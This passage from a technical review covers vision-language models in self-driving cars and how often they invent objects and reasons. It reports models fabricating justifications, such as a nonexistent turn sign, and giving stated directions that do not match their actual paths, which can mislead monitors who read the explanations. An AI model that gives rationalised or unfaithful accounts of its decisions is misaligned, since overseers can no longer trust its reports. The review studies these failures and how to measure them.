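Three vision-language models that answered from the camera images alone were 30% to 40% accurate, and 15% to 20% of their content was invented. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them because the merged list also uses lidar and radar.

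The table compares two kinds of input, so it supports cleaning up the detections before the language model receives them, but it is weaker evidence for the correction step that follows. In a separate test of the final object lists, the full system listed 0.1 nonexistent objects per scene, compared with 0.9 to 1.6 for other systems that use language models. Liu and colleagues rebuilt several of those systems from the published ideas, so the originals might perform better.

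The method is most promising for questions with a false premise, such as "How should the car pass the cyclist ahead?" when there is no cyclist. A language model tends to answer as if the cyclist were there, giving sensible advice about cyclists. If it must cite a cyclist from the list and the list contains none, it may reject the question instead. Liu and colleagues write that their design handles misleading premises better, but the rates in the table come from the standard questions. A proper test would pair questions about real objects with the same questions about absent ones, and count how often the system wrongly denies that a real object exists.

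DriveBench offers indirect evidence on how VLMs handle such questions without a check. Many of its questions are about an object at a particular position. When given a black image, which shows no object there, GPT-4o still matched its usual accuracy. It could not have done so if it had generally replied that no object was there.

If every detector misses a chain across a driveway, the object list will omit it, and the check would remove a VLM's correct warning about the chain. A vehicle should therefore respond cautiously to an unlisted obstacle rather than automatically dismiss it as false. The language models were also slow, taking 2.5 to 4.5 seconds per answer with the merged list. A car at 50 km/h travels 35 to 63 metres in that time.

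### Invented reasons in the training data

Some invented content enters a model through its training examples. Developers often have a large VLM write explanations for recorded drives and show it the path the car took. In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that showing the VLM this path encourages it to justify a known outcome. In one example, it explained a turn by citing a mandatory-turn sign that did not exist. Human raters found severe inventions in 50% of the explanations written with the future path and 29% of those written without it.

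One proposed remedy is to have a model write its decision before it is shown possible paths. A test of this approach used 500 demanding scenes in which the model had to choose the recorded path from several similar ones. Without further training, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly in 28.1% of scenes when the paths were visible from the start and in 56.6% when they appeared after its decision.

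The researchers then trained the model in several ways. With a reward for choosing the correct path, it reached 61.1% when the paths were visible from the start and 76.4% when they were hidden at first. The table covers only the versions with hidden paths. Its checklist contains facts about each scene that a good explanation should mention. A correct choice earns 0.6 points if the explanation covers 60% of the checklist by weight, and a wrong choice earns nothing. The faithfulness score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how well the explanation derives the decision from real evidence.

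| Training | Correct path | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 0.431 |
| Reward for the correct path | 76.4% | 0.442 |
| Reward for the correct path and the checklist | 77.9% | 0.658 |
| Imitating a larger model | 84.1% | 0.934 |

Rewarding only the correct path raised accuracy by almost 20 percentage points but barely improved the explanations, which a developer who measured only path choice would miss. The result was less extreme for a second model, Qwen3.5-4B, whose faithfulness rose from 0.738 to 0.805 with the same reward. The last row needs caution because the larger model that supplied the examples also scored faithfulness, and it may give higher scores to explanations that resemble its own. However, Huang and colleagues report that its scores agree strongly with human ones.

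### Whether the path follows the stated reasons

An explanation can describe the scene correctly and still have little connection to the planned path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compared the direction given in a VLA's explanation, left or right, with the side on which its planned path ended. The two matched in 187 of 202 scenes (93%) for AutoVLA, but in only 71 of 155 (46%) for Alpamayo 1.5, a newer VLA from NVIDIA, which is no better than chance.

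For Alpamayo 1.5, the median endpoints of the paths described in text as left and those described as right differed by one centimetre. For AutoVLA, the difference was 7.06 metres. The comparison does not show whether the text or the path was correct, but a plausibility check based only on Alpamayo's text could approve a sensible left turn when the car was about to go right.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which the tester also edits the text and checks whether the path changes, because the two could agree by coincidence. If changing "keep the lane" to "turn right" leaves the path the same, the stated decision did not determine the path.

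Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, varied the influence of Alpamayo 1.5's text instead. The model forms a path from random noise in ten steps. At each step, their program calculates how the path would change with the written reasons in the input and without them, then combines the two:

*v = v_without + w (v_with − v_without)*

The reasons have no effect when *w* is 0, their usual effect when *w* is 1, and double that effect when *w* is 2. Seo and Joa also trained a small controller to choose *w* at every step. They compared the settings in 300 simulated scenes and counted a scene as passed if the car stayed on the road and caused no collision.

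| Influence of the written reasons (*w*) | Scenes passed | Collisions caused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 243 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 254 | 10 |
| 1 | 252 | 13 |
| Chosen by the controller | 262 | 7 |

The reasons seem to help overall, since removing them led to more collisions, but they sometimes mislead the model. In one scene the text included a lane change that the road did not allow, and the path followed it. The controller reduced the text's influence in that scene. It beat the usual setting by ten scenes, which is promising but could be due to chance, because each setting had only one run per scene.

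These results are compatible with the weak match between Alpamayo's stated and actual directions, because text can affect a path, for example by slowing the car, without reliably determining whether the car goes left or right. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) lists both the link from scene to text and the link from text to action among the main unsolved problems of such systems.

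### Human ratings of rare real scenes

Xu and colleagues searched Waymo's driving records for rare events on which to test end-to-end systems. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, automatic rules and a vision-language model selected 0.1% of the distance, and people kept about a third of that. The dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds with images from eight cameras. The events include animals and furniture on the road, floods, cyclists losing control and people directing traffic at construction sites.

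Distance from the recorded path, a standard accuracy measure, works poorly here because several responses may be reasonable, such as braking behind an obstacle or steering around it. The researchers therefore asked trained raters to score three five-second paths for each scene. A path starts with ten points and loses two for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Leaving the road does not automatically count against a path, since it may be the best way to avoid a collision.

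The rater feedback score compares a system's path with these three. If it stays close enough to a rated path, it receives that path's rating *s*. Beyond that, the score falls quickly:

*score = s × 0.1^(d − 1)*

Here *d* is the forward or sideways distance from the rated path, whichever is worse, divided by the permitted distance. At speeds of at least 11 m/s, the permitted sideways distance is 1 metre after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. The benchmark uses the rated path that gives the best score, averages the scores at the two times, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

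Suppose a path matches one rated 10 after three seconds but is 2.7 metres to its side after five. Then *d* is 1.5, the second score is 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2, and the average of the two scores is 6.6.

The table shows selected scores on the hidden test scenes.

| System | Writes text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (2025) | Yes | 7.56 |
| UniPlan (2025) | No | 7.78 |
| Poutine (2025) | Yes | 7.99 |
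| DriveMA (2026) | Yes | 8.08 |
| GGDriver (2026) | No | 8.11 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with Seo and Joa's controller (2026) | Yes | 8.14 |

Progress by this measure has been slow since 2025, with a gain of about 0.15 points over Poutine. Scores vary with the kind of scene. Sun and colleagues report 8.77 for GGDriver at construction sites but 7.85 for scenes with cyclists. *DriveMA* (2026) reports 8.06 overall for its smaller version but only 7.25 on "Spotlight", a set of especially difficult scenes that Waymo's researchers selected by hand.

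Because the minimum score is 4, an average of 8.1 can hide serious errors. For example, a system would reach 8.1 if it scored 9 in 82% of the scenes and 4 in the other 18%. A path into oncoming traffic and a harmless path that no rater considered can both receive a 4, so the score does not measure how often a system's outputs are implausible.

The test is also open-loop, meaning the system plans from a recording and its plan never moves the car. In real driving, a small steering error changes the next camera image and can lead to a larger error. Xu and colleagues chose this design because realistic simulation of all the cameras would take too many resources.

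### Does broad pretraining help?

VLMs learn from large collections of images and text before they learn to drive. Supporters expect them to recognize a mattress or a flood even if their driving data contains neither. Xu and colleagues found that additional datasets clearly helped driving systems that use language models but helped others only slightly. They suggest that written reasoning helps a model apply general knowledge to new scenes. Alpamayo's result also supports pretraining, because the model reached the highest score in the table without itself being retrained on Waymo's data. Seo and Joa only adapted the images and paths to Waymo's vehicle and trained their small controller on 120 scenes.

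Critics can point to DriveBench, where general knowledge helped models write convincing answers about images they had not received. The advantage in driving is also small. GGDriver, which has no language model, scores higher than every VLA in its own comparison and only 0.025 points below Alpamayo. But its image network, DINOv2, had learned from a large general collection of pictures, so the comparison is better evidence against the need for language than against the need for broad pretraining.

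Both sides may be right about different factors in the product of risks. General knowledge could lower *p*, the chance of an implausible output, by helping the model recognize more objects. It could also raise *u*, the chance that the error goes unnoticed, because a wrong path comes with a fluent explanation. If *p* halves and *u* doubles, the risk stays the same.

The Waymo scores cannot settle this because they rate only the path. A better experiment would run systems with and without language models on the same rare scenes. It would count the implausible paths and how many of them a monitor or a person reading the explanations detects.
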